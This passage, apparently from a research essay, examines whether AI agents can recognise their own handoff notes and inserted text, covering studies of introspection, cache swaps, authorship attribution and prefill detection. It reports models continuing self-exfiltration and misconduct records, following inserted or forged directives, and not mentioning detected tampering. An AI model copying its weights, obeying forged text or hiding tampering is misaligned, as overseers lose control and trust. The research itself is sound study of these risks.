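The closest available comparison uses records of a single web search each. In *From Inertia to Objectivity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 245 searches whose results were clearly irrelevant, so the right next step was to search again. In one version, the context showed the model calling the search tool and receiving the results. In the other, the same results appeared as outside reference material. The table shows how often each model correctly searched again.

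| Model | Search shown as the model's own | Results shown as outside material |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-Max | 26% | 41% |

Every model was less likely to give up on a search that appeared to be its own, by 14 to 39 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a loss of objectivity about one's own actions. They found that superficial features of the results, such as snippet length, could not predict when a model's choice would change between versions.

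This check doesn't address the difference in format. In ordinary work, agents often call the search tool and then open one of the pages it returns. A model that had merely learned this sequence would open a page more often whenever the context showed a search call, whether the results were good or poor. When the results were good, every model did open a page more often after a search call. GPT-4.1, for example, correctly opened a page 98% of the time after a search that appeared to be its own, and 86% of the time when the results came from outside.

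Having actually written the searches doesn't seem to have widened the gap much. Qwen3-Max wrote the search queries for the whole benchmark, so it was the only one of the six models judging its own searches, yet its gap of 15 points was the second smallest. When Xiao and Yu changed only the label on a list of failed searches, they detected no effect. The gap that Zhang and colleagues measured may therefore depend on showing the search as a tool call in the model's own turn, and a sentence such as "you ran this search" might not have the same effect.

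## How a model checks inserted words against what it had been about to say

The models that took over GPT-4o mini's trades were not told that another model had made them, but they may have been able to detect it. A language model predicts each word before reading it, and words that somebody else inserted may not fit the prediction. Experiments that alter a model's internal computation suggest that some models use these earlier predictions when asked whether they meant to say something. But the predictions depend on the text before the inserted words, and a successor usually receives a handoff note without the text that led up to it.

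### What a model stores as it reads

A model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. It uses these to compute two more lists for each token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to calculate how much attention to give each earlier token, and it takes information from those tokens' values. The software stores the keys and values in a key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

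A token's key and value depend only on that token and the text before it, so those at the end of a user's message are computed before the reply exists. They can still contain a prediction about the reply.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that changing this stored computation can affect what a model says later. While Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first exchange of a conversation, they added a pattern of activations associated with a concept, such as death or music. They then removed the pattern and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. With the question alone, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without the injection and 0.3% with it. When the prompt also explained how the cache could give a model access to its earlier states, the probability was 0.8% without the injection and 39.9% with it. The text was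 the same with and without the injection, so the difference must have come through the cache.

The model can recompute everything in the cache from the text. If the software discards the cache and sends the same conversation again, the same weights compute the same keys and values, apart from small rounding differences.

### A word the model did not choose

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude models what word came to mind as they read a sentence, such as one about an old clock ticking on a wall. Lindsey wrote the model's reply for it, using a random word such as "bread", then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models typically called it an accident.

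Anyone who read the conversation could have reached the same verdict, because the word had nothing to do with the sentence. Lindsey therefore changed the model's activations and left the text alone. Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about bread, then subtracted the average for 100 other words to get a pattern for "bread". The pattern may resemble a plan to say the word, because the model was about to talk about bread at that point. Lindsey then added the pattern to the activations on the sentence's tokens, before the inserted word.

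With the pattern in place, models were more likely to accept the word as intended, and they invented reasons for having said it. Claude Opus 4.1 gave one reason confidently, but in the "bread" example it began to explain the connection, recognised that the explanation was bizarre and backed away from it.

Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentence and word, and measured the apology rate, the share of trials in which the model disowned the word. Several controls narrowed down the cause of the change:

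- Adding the pattern for a different random word tested whether any disturbance would do. Lindsey measured the drop in apologies against this condition or the one with no injection, whichever had fewer apologies.
- Adding the matching pattern *after* the inserted word, while the model read the question about it, did not produce a similar drop.
- Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten what it read.

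Lindsey gives the apology rates only in a chart. They dropped most in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and dropped less in many of the other seven released models, which go back to Claude 3 Haiku. In Opus 4.1, the injection worked best slightly over halfway through the layers. It had no effect about two thirds of the way through, where the model was best at reporting injected thoughts, so checking inserted words and reporting injected thoughts probably rely on different mechanisms.

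Lindsey proposes that the model compares the inserted word with its own earlier prediction, which serves as a record of what it intended. Alternatively, the injection may have made the sentence itself seem related to bread, as a commenter roughly suggested in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*. The copying test shows that the model could still read the sentence's words, but not that it still associated the same things with them. The Alignment Forum post *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* describes the general problem that an intervention can change a model's report without going through the state the report is about. Here the injection could have changed the verdict by making "bread" a reasonable answer, whether or not the model consulted anything like an intention.

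In both explanations, the verdict depends on what the model computed at the words before "bread".

### Swapping the stored state

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied a model's plan for a whole answer rather than a single word. They wrote eight pairs of requests. In each pair, one request left the topic open (such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and the other fixed it (such as a request to describe haggis). Across 50 sampled answers to each open request, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct chose the same topic much more consistently than the version without chat training. It seems to settle on a topic before it writes the first word.

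The chat model was less certain in predicting the rest of the answer when an opening on a different topic, such as "Haggis is", was inserted after the open request than when the same opening followed the request about haggis. The version without chat training was less certain after the request about haggis.

In the main test, the system prompt told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. The model answered, then examined its answer and labeled it "prefilled" or "not prefilled". G. and Lindsey replaced the keys and values stored for the user's message with those computed from the other request in the pair. They could make this swap after the answer was complete, leaving every word of the conversation and the stored state of the answer unchanged.

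In the first version of the test, the model answered the open request freely and, without a swap, correctly said that its answer was not prefilled. When the researchers swapped in the stored state from the request about haggis, the model wrongly said that its answer was prefilled. Swapping from the first token of the answer produced this error for five of the eight topics, and the researchers could produce it for all eight by choosing when to make the swap.

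In the second version, they inserted an opening on a fixed topic after the open request. They used the five topics for which the model reliably detected a short insertion, and it gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. After they swapped in the state from the matching request, this probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth, chemical elements. This result is more informative than the first because tampering of any kind might make a model more likely to answer "prefilled", but here it made the model less likely to give that answer when it was correct.

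The model's stated reasons were poor evidence of how it had decided. The system prompt suggested looking for changes of style, and in one transcript the model judged that an answer had been prefilled because a phrase about a summer sky at dusk seemed more poetic than its usual writing. But the swaps reversed the model's verdicts without changing the style of the text.

G. and Lindsey describe the swapped state as the model's stored intent, but it also contains the user's request. If the state records that the user asked about haggis, an answer about pizza looks out of place and one about haggis looks natural, even to a model that stores no plan. A cleaner test would use two open requests with slightly different wording, where the model reliably chooses pizza after one and sushi after the other. Swapping the stored state between them would change the plan while leaving the question nearly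 the same. So far, the experiment shows that the verdict depends on the stored state of the user's message, but not that it depends on an intention in that state.

The experiment also tested only one model, well behind the current best, on simple requests. G. and Lindsey say that an agent's context mixes the model's own words with large amounts of text from tools and files, and that they don't know how a model recognizes its own words there.

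### Is this introspection?

Researchers disagree about whether such results show that a model has direct access to its own states. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a process counts as introspection only if it gives a model more reliable information about its internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation. By this standard, a model's calling "bread" an accident is little evidence of introspection, because an outsider could infer the same thing from the text. Lindsey's injection results are harder to explain this way, because the text of the conversation is the same with or without an injection before the question.

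Most of the dispute concerns another experiment in Lindsey's paper. Lindsey told models that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether they detected one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this with two large open models and 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Its wrong guess was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without knowing what it is, and fill in a likely word.

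An earlier version of their paper went further and claimed evidence of direct access. At some layers, the injected model answered yes less often when they asked whether *another* model had received an injection than when they asked about itself. But the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they rewrote the long prompt to ask about the model itself, the rate of "yes" was similarly low, which suggests that length had produced the gap. A short prompt about another model narrowed the gap but often did not close it. They are now less confident in direct access, though they still think the models introspect in a limited way.

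Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can tell an injection from an odd prompt. In some trials they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept, without changing the activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both detected real injections, often reported an injection in these trials too. The models still couldn't tell the two apart when given "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer. General sensitivity to anything irregular would explain this. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also describe the ability as anomaly detection, but they find it robust across prompts and consider it real introspective awareness, which emerges from training after the initial training on text.

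These criticisms apply less directly to the check for inserted words, where the content mattered. A signal that only marks something as unusual cannot explain why the injected word had to match the inserted one, or why changing the request to match a rejected opening made the model accept it. Lederman and Mahowald also replaced the model's "Ok" with the concept word before asking about injections. Without an injection, neither model ever took the odd word as a sign of one, so noticing a strange word in one's turn and reporting an injected thought seem to be separate abilities.

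Singh and colleagues would still object that a model can compare a word with a prediction without representing the prediction *as* its own intention. That objection seems right, but it matters much less for handoff notes than for the question of whether models have self-knowledge. The model needs the earlier text whether it remembers an intention, reuses a prediction or judges from the text what reply would have been sensible.

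### What a successor can check

None of these experiments involved a handoff note, so the following argument is an inference from them.

Just before the predecessor writes a note, its stored state reflects the whole record of its work. In the date-handling example, it may have found another program that calls parse_date, and its next words are likely to mention keeping the old interface. If somebody replaced its note at that moment and asked whether it had meant to write the replacement, the predecessor could compare the replacement with this state.

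When the run ends, the software passes on the note without the key-value cache. If the successor also received the full record, it could recompute the same state, and losing the cache would not matter. The models that inherited GPT-4o mini's trades were roughly in this position, and could in principle have compared each trade with what they would have done at that point. A successor that has only the note cannot rebuild the state from which its predecessor wrote it. It can still compare the note with what it would say, given its own instructions and the rest of its context.

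The difference is easier to see in terms of surprise, which is

S = −ln P(text | what came before it).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predecessor had a 30% chance of stating the aim of keeping the old interface, for a surprise of 1.2. Because the successor hasn't seen the other program, it might give that aim a probability of 0.2%, for a surprise of 6.2. A forged note that states an obvious aim, getting all the tests to pass, could easily have a lower surprise than the real one. A successor that relied on resemblance would then doubt the genuine aim and accept the forged one. The aims most worth handing over may look the least familiar, because they rest on something only the predecessor had seen.

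Resemblance does carry some information. G. and Lindsey had five models read answers written by themselves and by one another. Every model's predictions were most certain when it read its own text, and for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct this was also true when the text appeared in a user's turn or without chat formatting. This difference in certainty was close to zero in the smallest models tested and largest in those with around 70 billion parameters. A successor may therefore process a note from its own model more easily than one from a different model. But another instance with the same weights would write equally familiar text, even if it had worked on a different task for a different user, so the successor could at most infer from familiarity which model wrote the note.

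A model may find its own text easy to predict and still fail to say that it wrote the text. When G. and Lindsey split the effect of their swap into a part related to surprise and a remainder, only the remainder changed the verdict.

If this argument is right, a successor has no internal record to check the claim "you wrote this note" against. When a note appears in a user turn or a tool result, the model was never about to produce those words there, so it has no plan to compare them with. When a summary appears in an assistant turn, as in OpenCode, the model would have had a prediction just before it, but that prediction comes from the shortened context, so a real summary could look like an insertion.

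In Lindsey's experiment, a model that accepted "bread" as its own word also invented a reason for it. The example note omits the reason for keeping the old interface, so a successor that takes the aim as its own might similarly invent a plausible reason and then treat it as its predecessor's. No experiment described here tested this.

Researchers could test the argument by repeating G. and Lindsey's experiment but replacing the user's message with a short summary before the model examines its answer. If the model could still tell its own openings from inserted ones written in the same style, the check would not depend on the original text, and the argument would fail. In a second test, many instances of one model would do the same task under the same instructions and write notes. If a successor could pick out its own predecessor's note without help from the facts in it, that would show that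 notes carry some trace of the run that produced them. Engineers could also give the successor some of the stored state it now lacks by passing on the key-value cache with the note.

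## Whether models disown turns they did not write, and whether that stops them

A successor has no memory of writing a handoff note, so it has to judge whether it wrote one from the text and its context. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, calls this kind of task "amnesic authorship attribution". A model that did it well, and acted on its judgment, would have some protection against a forged note. Some recent models can tell when somebody has inserted words into their turn. But these models often follow text before disowning it, and they also often abandon text that they accept as their own.

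### Recognising one's own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, showed models two summaries of a news article and asked which one they had written. GPT-4 picked its own 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But when it saw only one summary, it hardly ever said it was the author, even when it was. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to claim authorship too often. A handoff note is like the single summary, because the model has no other text to compare it with.

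The researchers then labelled the two summaries with their sources, sometimes falsely, and asked the models which was better. On one of two collections of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, but on the other, swapping the labels made no clear difference.

Later studies found that models were poor at telling whether a single text was their own. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) asked each of ten models whether it had written each of 1,000 texts, 100 of which were its own. Always answering "no" would have been 90% accurate, but the models averaged 72.3% on texts of about 500 words. Their answers mostly reflected how readily each model claimed any text. GPT-5 almost never claimed one, and in one case reasoned that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain. GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of all the texts. When the models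 had to pick the author from a list, 97.7% of their answers for the longer texts named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. They seemed to associate good writing with the best-known developers.

Because a habit of saying "no" can look like skill, researchers often report balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of own texts claimed + share of other texts disowned)

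In *Style, Not Self*, five models judging whether they had written a single piece of code scored between 49% and 58%. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50%. When they chose between two pieces, most tended to claim the longer and better documented one. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked its own code 83.9% of the time against DeepSeek-V3, whose code was usually shorter, and 31.5% of the time against GPT-5, whose code was usually longer.

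An older open model did much better on short summaries. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own summaries, and almost zero that it had written human ones. It was similarly confident that it had written summaries produced by the version of the model without chat training, which it plausibly could have written. When G. had the chat model write summaries in character, the probability that it claimed them ranged from 0.89 for a librarian to 0.05 for a pirate, although the same weights had written both. A successor that judged this way would disown a genuine note written in an odd voice and accept a stranger's note written in ordinary assistant prose.

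The newest models may be better at this, so the failures that Bai and colleagues found in 2025 could be out of date. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that two frontier models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon, could often name a text's author from one sample. They named the right author for 57.7% to 60.8% of texts by writers they rated as most familiar, and for 1.3% to 4.2% of texts by writers they rated as unfamiliar.

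The turn a text appears in can also determine whether a model claims it as its own, regardless of the text's style. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put the same message in an assistant, user or system turn and asked 25 open models who had written it. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the message was in the assistant turn, and at most 0.07 when it was in a user or system turn. In the main test, seven of the 25 models reliably made this distinction, whether or not they had produced the text.

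Thirteen models, including those seven, internally represented text in their own turn differently from the same text elsewhere. Li and colleagues edited this internal mark in six models, giving an assistant message the values of a user message, and the models stopped claiming the message as their own. The edits also changed how some of them played a guessing game in which the right move depended on who had sent a message, although nobody asked them about authorship. Position can therefore affect what a model does as well as what it says about itself. A note in a user turn presumably lacks this mark, even under a heading such as "your notes".

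Training may make a model's recognition of its own text depend less on which turn the text appears in. G. and Lindsey examined the open model OLMo-3 32B after successive stages of training. After the first stage of chat training, the model read its own text with more certainty than other models' text, but only in an assistant turn. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between answers, this was also true in a user turn. A model might then find its own note familiar wherever the note appears, though greater certainty does not mean that the model would say it wrote the note.

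### Indie games or blockbusters

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* tests what happens when somebody fabricates part of a model's turn. The main experiment used trivial choices, such as tea or coffee, rather than controversial subjects, because a model that rejects an inserted plan to seize power may be rejecting the plan without having noticed the insertion. The researchers generated the choices with GPT-5 and had 1,527 after removing duplicates. They put each question to a model in seven wordings and kept it for that model only if the answer was the same every time. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 346 and 673 for each of seven other models.

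On one question, Opus consistently preferred indie games to blockbusters. To make it appear to favour blockbusters, the researchers wrote the beginning of its reasoning, the opening words of its answer, or a complete earlier answer.

In the third version, the conversation showed the assistant choosing blockbusters and praising their "wow factor". The user then said "Got it" and asked for one final answer. Opus chose indie games, explaining that they take more creative risks. This version is the most like a handoff note containing the claim "you decided this", because the decision is already complete and the model begins a new turn after reading it. The other two versions stop mid-sentence, and the model has to finish the sentence. The third version still differs from a note in an important way, because the fabricated decision is in the assistant's turn.

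The researchers call it resistance when a model departs from the inserted position. To measure detection, they asked the model afterwards whether any of the assistant's earlier text had come from tampering, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning.

In the main experiment, the tested model had written the inserted text itself, in a separate conversation where the researchers told it which option to argue for. "Not me" was the correct answer about the conversation being tested, but a model that answered "me" was right in one sense, because the same weights had produced the text.

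### Saying "not me" and changing course

Opus 4.5 distinguished inserted reasoning from its own with a balanced accuracy of 67.6%. It never disowned its genuine text, so it must have flagged about 35% of the insertions. It departed from the inserted position 48.6% of the time. The table gives its results, as shares of all trials, when the insertion argued against its usual preference.

| What the researchers inserted | Flagged as "not me" | Flagged, but followed | Not flagged, but departed from |
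|---|---|---|---|
| Start of its reasoning | about 35% | 11% | 25% |
| Opening words of its answer | about 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier answer | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Across all models, types of insertion and directions of argument, a model's ability to spot insertions hardly correlated with its ability to resist them (r = 0.08).

That correlation compares averages, so it doesn't rule out a link within individual trials. The table implies such a link for inserted reasoning, since Opus departed from about two thirds of the insertions it flagged and about four in ten of those it didn't. The link is weaker or absent for the opening words of an answer.

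Even where detection and resistance are linked, some of the detection may result from the resistance. The researchers asked about tampering only after the model had responded, so a model that had changed its answer could see the contradiction and infer that the first answer wasn't its own. When Opus flagged a complete earlier answer and explained why, it cited such a contradiction in 50.2% of cases.

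### What drives each response

To separate style from content, the researchers had other models rephrase the inserted text while keeping its position and arguments. They also compared insertions that opposed the tested model's preference with insertions that supported it. They report the effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p).

For Opus 4.5, another model's style multiplied the odds of detection by 4.73, and opposition to its preference multiplied them by 1.74. If the detection rate started at 10%, for example, style would raise it to about 34% and opposition to about 16%. Opposition multiplied the odds of resistance by 32.4, which would raise a 10% rate to about 78%, while style had little or no effect on resistance.

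Preference strongly predicted resistance in all eight models, with odds ratios from 6.5 to 32.4. Style strongly influenced detection in the three Claude models, but Gemini 3 Flash responded to content rather than style, and the other four models flagged almost nothing in the standard test. Some of those four reacted only to extreme changes in style. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1.0% of insertions rewritten in capitals with many exclamation marks, but 95.7% of those in a cutesy internet dialect. DeepSeek V3 accepted nearly every insertion in pirate dialect as its own.

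Opus detected far fewer insertions when the researchers gave the writer of the insertions five genuine answers to imitate. Its detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for inserted reasoning, and from 9% to zero for a complete earlier answer. Its resistance also fell, but by less. Real handoff notes normally come from the same model that reads them, so a successor would rarely be able to tell from style that a note came from the wrong task or from a run that had gone wrong.

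The wording of the question also mattered. Opus's balanced accuracy in detecting contrary inserted reasoning rose to 96% when it could reason before answering. For a complete earlier answer, accuracy rose from near chance to about 70% when Opus could reason first or was given a detailed description of how such insertions work. The low rates in the table therefore understate how well Opus can detect insertions when it has a reason to look for them.

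Opus's explanations may not accurately describe how it detects inserted reasoning. In 97.0% of the cases where it flagged such reasoning, it cited an unusual structure, mostly the visible tag that opened the reasoning section. But its genuine responses in the printed examples have the same tag, and with a balanced accuracy of 96%, it can have wrongly flagged only a small share of genuine responses. If the other genuine responses also had the tag, Opus must have been using something else too. Lindsey suggests that a model might check text against its own earlier intentions, but these experiments did not look inside the models.

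### Dropping an answer while accepting it as one's own

When Opus departed from a fabricated earlier answer, it usually still said the answer was its own. Judging from the last row of the table, it departed in about a third of trials and answered "me" in roughly five out of six of those. Part of this may be caution, since "me" was its usual reply to the short question. But some of its comments treated the fabricated answer as a real one. After switching its choice from an open-plan office to a private nook, for example, it explained that its first answer had leaned toward what sounds good socially.

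The same thing happened with weightier questions. The researchers put together 331 items on ethics and how an AI should behave, and inserted reasoning or answers that contradicted the models' usual views. With inserted reasoning, Opus's resistance rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, while its balanced accuracy in detection fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. In one trial, the fabricated answer said it was immoral to wake a niece for school. Opus reversed this and said its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree". Almost none of the responses identified the inserted text as someone else's.

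Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much the same with its oil stocks in the trading simulation. Both are cases of ownership without commitment.

One variation did change what models believed about authorship before they acted, by adding a system prompt warning that somebody might have inserted some of the assistant's text. Opus's resistance to contrary insertions rose by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on the type of insertion, and its detection of them rose by 24 to 28 points. This suggests that doubt about authorship can make a model less likely to stick to a past statement. However, the warning also told the model to refuse to be steered by text that wasn't its own, so following that instruction could explain much of the increase. Opus also departed from its genuine earlier answers more often, in 12% of trials with the warning and 1% without it.

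### Records of an agent's work

The researchers next used 500 synthetic records of agents misbehaving, for example by copying a model's weights without permission. They cut off each record before a late step in the misconduct and asked a model to continue. When they then asked who had produced the earlier messages, Opus 4.5 disowned those messages in 88% of the records.

That figure has no control for false alarms, because the researchers had no genuine records of Opus behaving so badly and could not check whether it would disown those too. A model that denied all serious misconduct would score just as highly, even if it could not tell which turns it had written.

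Most recent models did not continue the misconduct. GPT-5.2 avoided it in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. They often just went back to the user's legitimate task. Opus 4.5 openly acknowledged the earlier wrongdoing in about 48% of cases, more than any other model, and most models did so in fewer than 10%. (Kirk, Souly and colleagues later developed a similar evaluation, in *Evaluating Whether AI Models Would Sabotage AI Safety Research*.)

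Anthropic had seen a different response in Claude Opus 4. In the 2025 system card that the paper quotes, the company reported that once this model believed it had begun an attempt to copy itself elsewhere, it generally continued. Anthropic interpreted this as too much deference to a user who was, in these cases, "a past instance of itself". Developers rarely explain a model's persistence by its relation to an earlier instance, as Anthropic does here. The explanation appeals to obedience, though, and the paper mentions no comparison in which another agent had begun the attempt.

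For harmless work, the researchers could include controls because each of six models had produced its own genuine records. Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of record. Asked the same plain question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80.0% on coding tasks and 52.3% on chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41.0% and 74.0%. When the question did not mention that anyone might have inserted messages, most scores were close to 50%.

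Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were also more likely to claim coding records as their own when the work succeeded than when it failed. After reading a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini claimed it and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." This is self-attribution bias in reverse, since a good result makes the action appear to be the model's own. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, disowned nearly all the coding records, including most of its own successful ones. If successors read notes as Gemini read these records, they would more readily claim a note that reports 44 passing tests than one that reports three failures, even if the same predecessor wrote both.

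Some models picked up on clues that the researchers had not meant to leave. The testing software had added tags with encoded identifiers to some of GPT-5.2's messages. The software's transcript viewer did not show these tags, but Opus 4.5 could see them and sometimes cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the text. Keeping the tags changed its attribution rate by 24 percentage points on chats and by about 8 points in the opposite direction on coding tasks. Agent software often adds its own headings and markers to notes, and these might also unintentionally influence a successor's judgment.

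To give every model the same material, the researchers also took 198 public conversations and replaced one assistant turn in each. They asked 14 models how likely it was that somebody had inserted the turn. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80, while GPT-4o scored 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. The tested models had not written the original turns either, so this result shows that some models can detect a turn that doesn't fit its surroundings, but it is little evidence of whether a model can recognize its own writing.

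Models that could detect a replacement seldom mentioned it unless asked. When researchers told the models to continue, fewer than 1% of any model's responses referred to tampering. In one test, the researchers inserted a reply about an unrelated programming tool into a conversation about a painful dispute. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of insertion at 100 out of 100 when asked directly, but when told to continue, it returned to the dispute without mentioning the strange reply. An engineer therefore cannot conclude from a successor's silence that it accepts a note as its own.

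### Aims that fit and aims that clash

None of these experiments changed the name on a handoff note, so applying their results to notes is an inference. If a successor treats a recorded aim as Opus treated an inserted answer, how well the aim fits the model's own dispositions should matter a great deal. A model that tends to preserve compatibility would keep parse_date and have little reason to check who decided to keep it. A model that tends to remove unused code might delete the function, perhaps remarking that it had been too cautious before. In either case, naming the predecessor or another agent as the author might change little.

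Authorship can matter more when the model has no firm preference. The researchers found Opus easier to sway on questions it had answered less consistently, but no better or worse at noticing the insertion. Models probably have no firm preference about many of the aims in real notes, since a model is unlikely to have a settled view about parse_date before it has seen the code. The label did make some difference in Wang and Koch's moral dilemmas, even for newer models.

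A clash does not guarantee rejection either. In an example from *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 followed a hostile directive that the system prompt presented as "my own decision", even though its reasoning attributed the directive to the assistant.

A test of notes would therefore need some runs with no note, to show what the model does by default. Suppose that 90 of 100 successors keep the old interface after a note credited to them, 88 after the same note credited to another agent, and 87 without a note (invented figures). The note would then have changed almost nothing, because the model already tended to keep the interface. If the figures were 60, 45 and 20, the note would clearly matter, and the 15-point difference between the two labels would be worth explaining. Researchers would learn most by testing aims that the model neither pursues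 by default nor firmly opposes.

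## Notes read by a fresh session of the same model

No study appears to have tested note authorship directly. The closest comparison is Ni's test of Qwen3.5-27B, in which replaying a worked answer reduced the effect of wrong advice whether or not the answer appeared as the model's own. On questions the model got right only some of the time, a correct answer reduced the effect of a wrong claim made without an argument by 22.3 percentage points when replayed as the model's own and by 22.2 points when quoted as someone else's. When a persuasive argument accompanied the wrong claim, the reductions were 16.3 and 15.8 points. The data can't rule out an ownership effect of five points, but one of 20 points, like the rough estimate for Gemma, would have been hard to miss.

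The source of the wrong advice mattered more. Crediting it to the session's organiser or a named professor, instead of another participant, raised Qwen's error rate by about 10 points when the advice was a bare claim and about 25 points when it included a false argument. Stating the advice firmly ("The answer is B") instead of tentatively ("I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure") raised the error rate by 16 and 27 points respectively. A successor may therefore respond more to how firmly a note states an aim than to whether it wrote the note.

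Several other experiments have a model read notes from earlier sessions without varying who wrote them. They cannot measure the effect of attribution, but they help explain what else makes a later session follow a note.

### A lesson written after bad luck

Some agents write lessons from finished tasks and read them before similar ones. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether one run's bad luck could affect the next run's decision through such a lesson. Each of the 256 invented tasks was a routine job, such as exporting data or sending invoices, with two tools that cost the same and differed only in reliability. In a sample task, one tool had succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs (84%) and the other in 145 of 240 (60%). Nakayashiki chose the numbers so that one more success or failure could not change which tool was better.

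For each task, Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent used one of the tools, and chose whether the run succeeded or failed. Failures were temporary faults, such as a server that was briefly unavailable, and were not evidence of the tool's reliability. A model then read the run and wrote a lesson from it, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published method for turning an agent's past runs into reusable memories. ReasoningBank has separate instructions for successes and failures. After a failure, the model has to reflect on why the run failed and suggest how to prevent a repeat.

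A fresh session of the same model then chose which tool to call first in the next run. It saw both tools' success counts, the result of the previous run and one memory item. This item was one of the following:

- the lesson from the previous run
- a lesson the model had written about the same choice of tool with the opposite result
- an irrelevant fact about the job
- an order to use the worse tool, with no reason given

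The lesson from the previous run gave the successor no new evidence about the tools. Eleven models produced 90,084 answers in total.

### Working out the lesson's effect

The table shows how often successors chose the worse tool when the previous run had used the better one.

| Memory item | Previous run succeeded | Previous run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson from that run | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| Lesson from the opposite result | 0.2% | 0.4% |
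| Irrelevant fact | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Order to use the worse tool | 15.0% | 17.6% |

A failure might put a successor off the better tool even without a lesson. To remove that influence, Nakayashiki used a difference-in-differences, which compares the change after a failure when the successor has a lesson with the same change when it has an irrelevant fact:

effect = (lesson, failed − lesson, succeeded) − (fact, failed − fact, succeeded)

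= (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The paper reports this as +0.112 (95% interval 0.097 to 0.126). Successors with an irrelevant fact hardly reacted to the reported failure, so almost none of the change came from the failure alone.

The lesson also had almost no effect alone. When successors read a lesson from a failure but learned that the previous run had succeeded, they chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. The effect required both the lesson and the reported failure. Nakayashiki did not test a memory item that repeated the failure without giving advice, so reading about the failure twice might account for some of the effect.

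Good luck did not have a similar effect. When the previous run had used the worse tool and happened to succeed, the corresponding figure was (0.4 − 0.0) − (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.2 points. One reason may be that the instructions for failures are written as if something went wrong and needs fixing. After a lucky success, the success counts are still evidence against the worse tool.

### Six models followed the lesson and five mostly did not

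The models differed widely, which the averages do not show. The first column of figures below is the difference-in-differences after a chance failure. The second is how much the unexplained order raised the rate of choosing the worse tool, averaged over all four kinds of previous run.

| Model | Lesson after a chance failure | Unexplained order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +0.352 | +0.514 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.277 | +0.210 |
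| Mistral Large 4 | +0.166 | +0.232 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.125 | +0.546 |
| Kimi K3 | +0.125 | 0.000 |
| Grok 4.7 | +0.105 | +0.004 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.047 | 0.000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.031 | +0.004 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.000 | +0.001 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Nakayashiki classifies the first six models as carrying the chance outcome forward. For the Claude and GPT models, the data rule out an effect as large as 0.10, but not a smaller one. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna probably have small positive effects.

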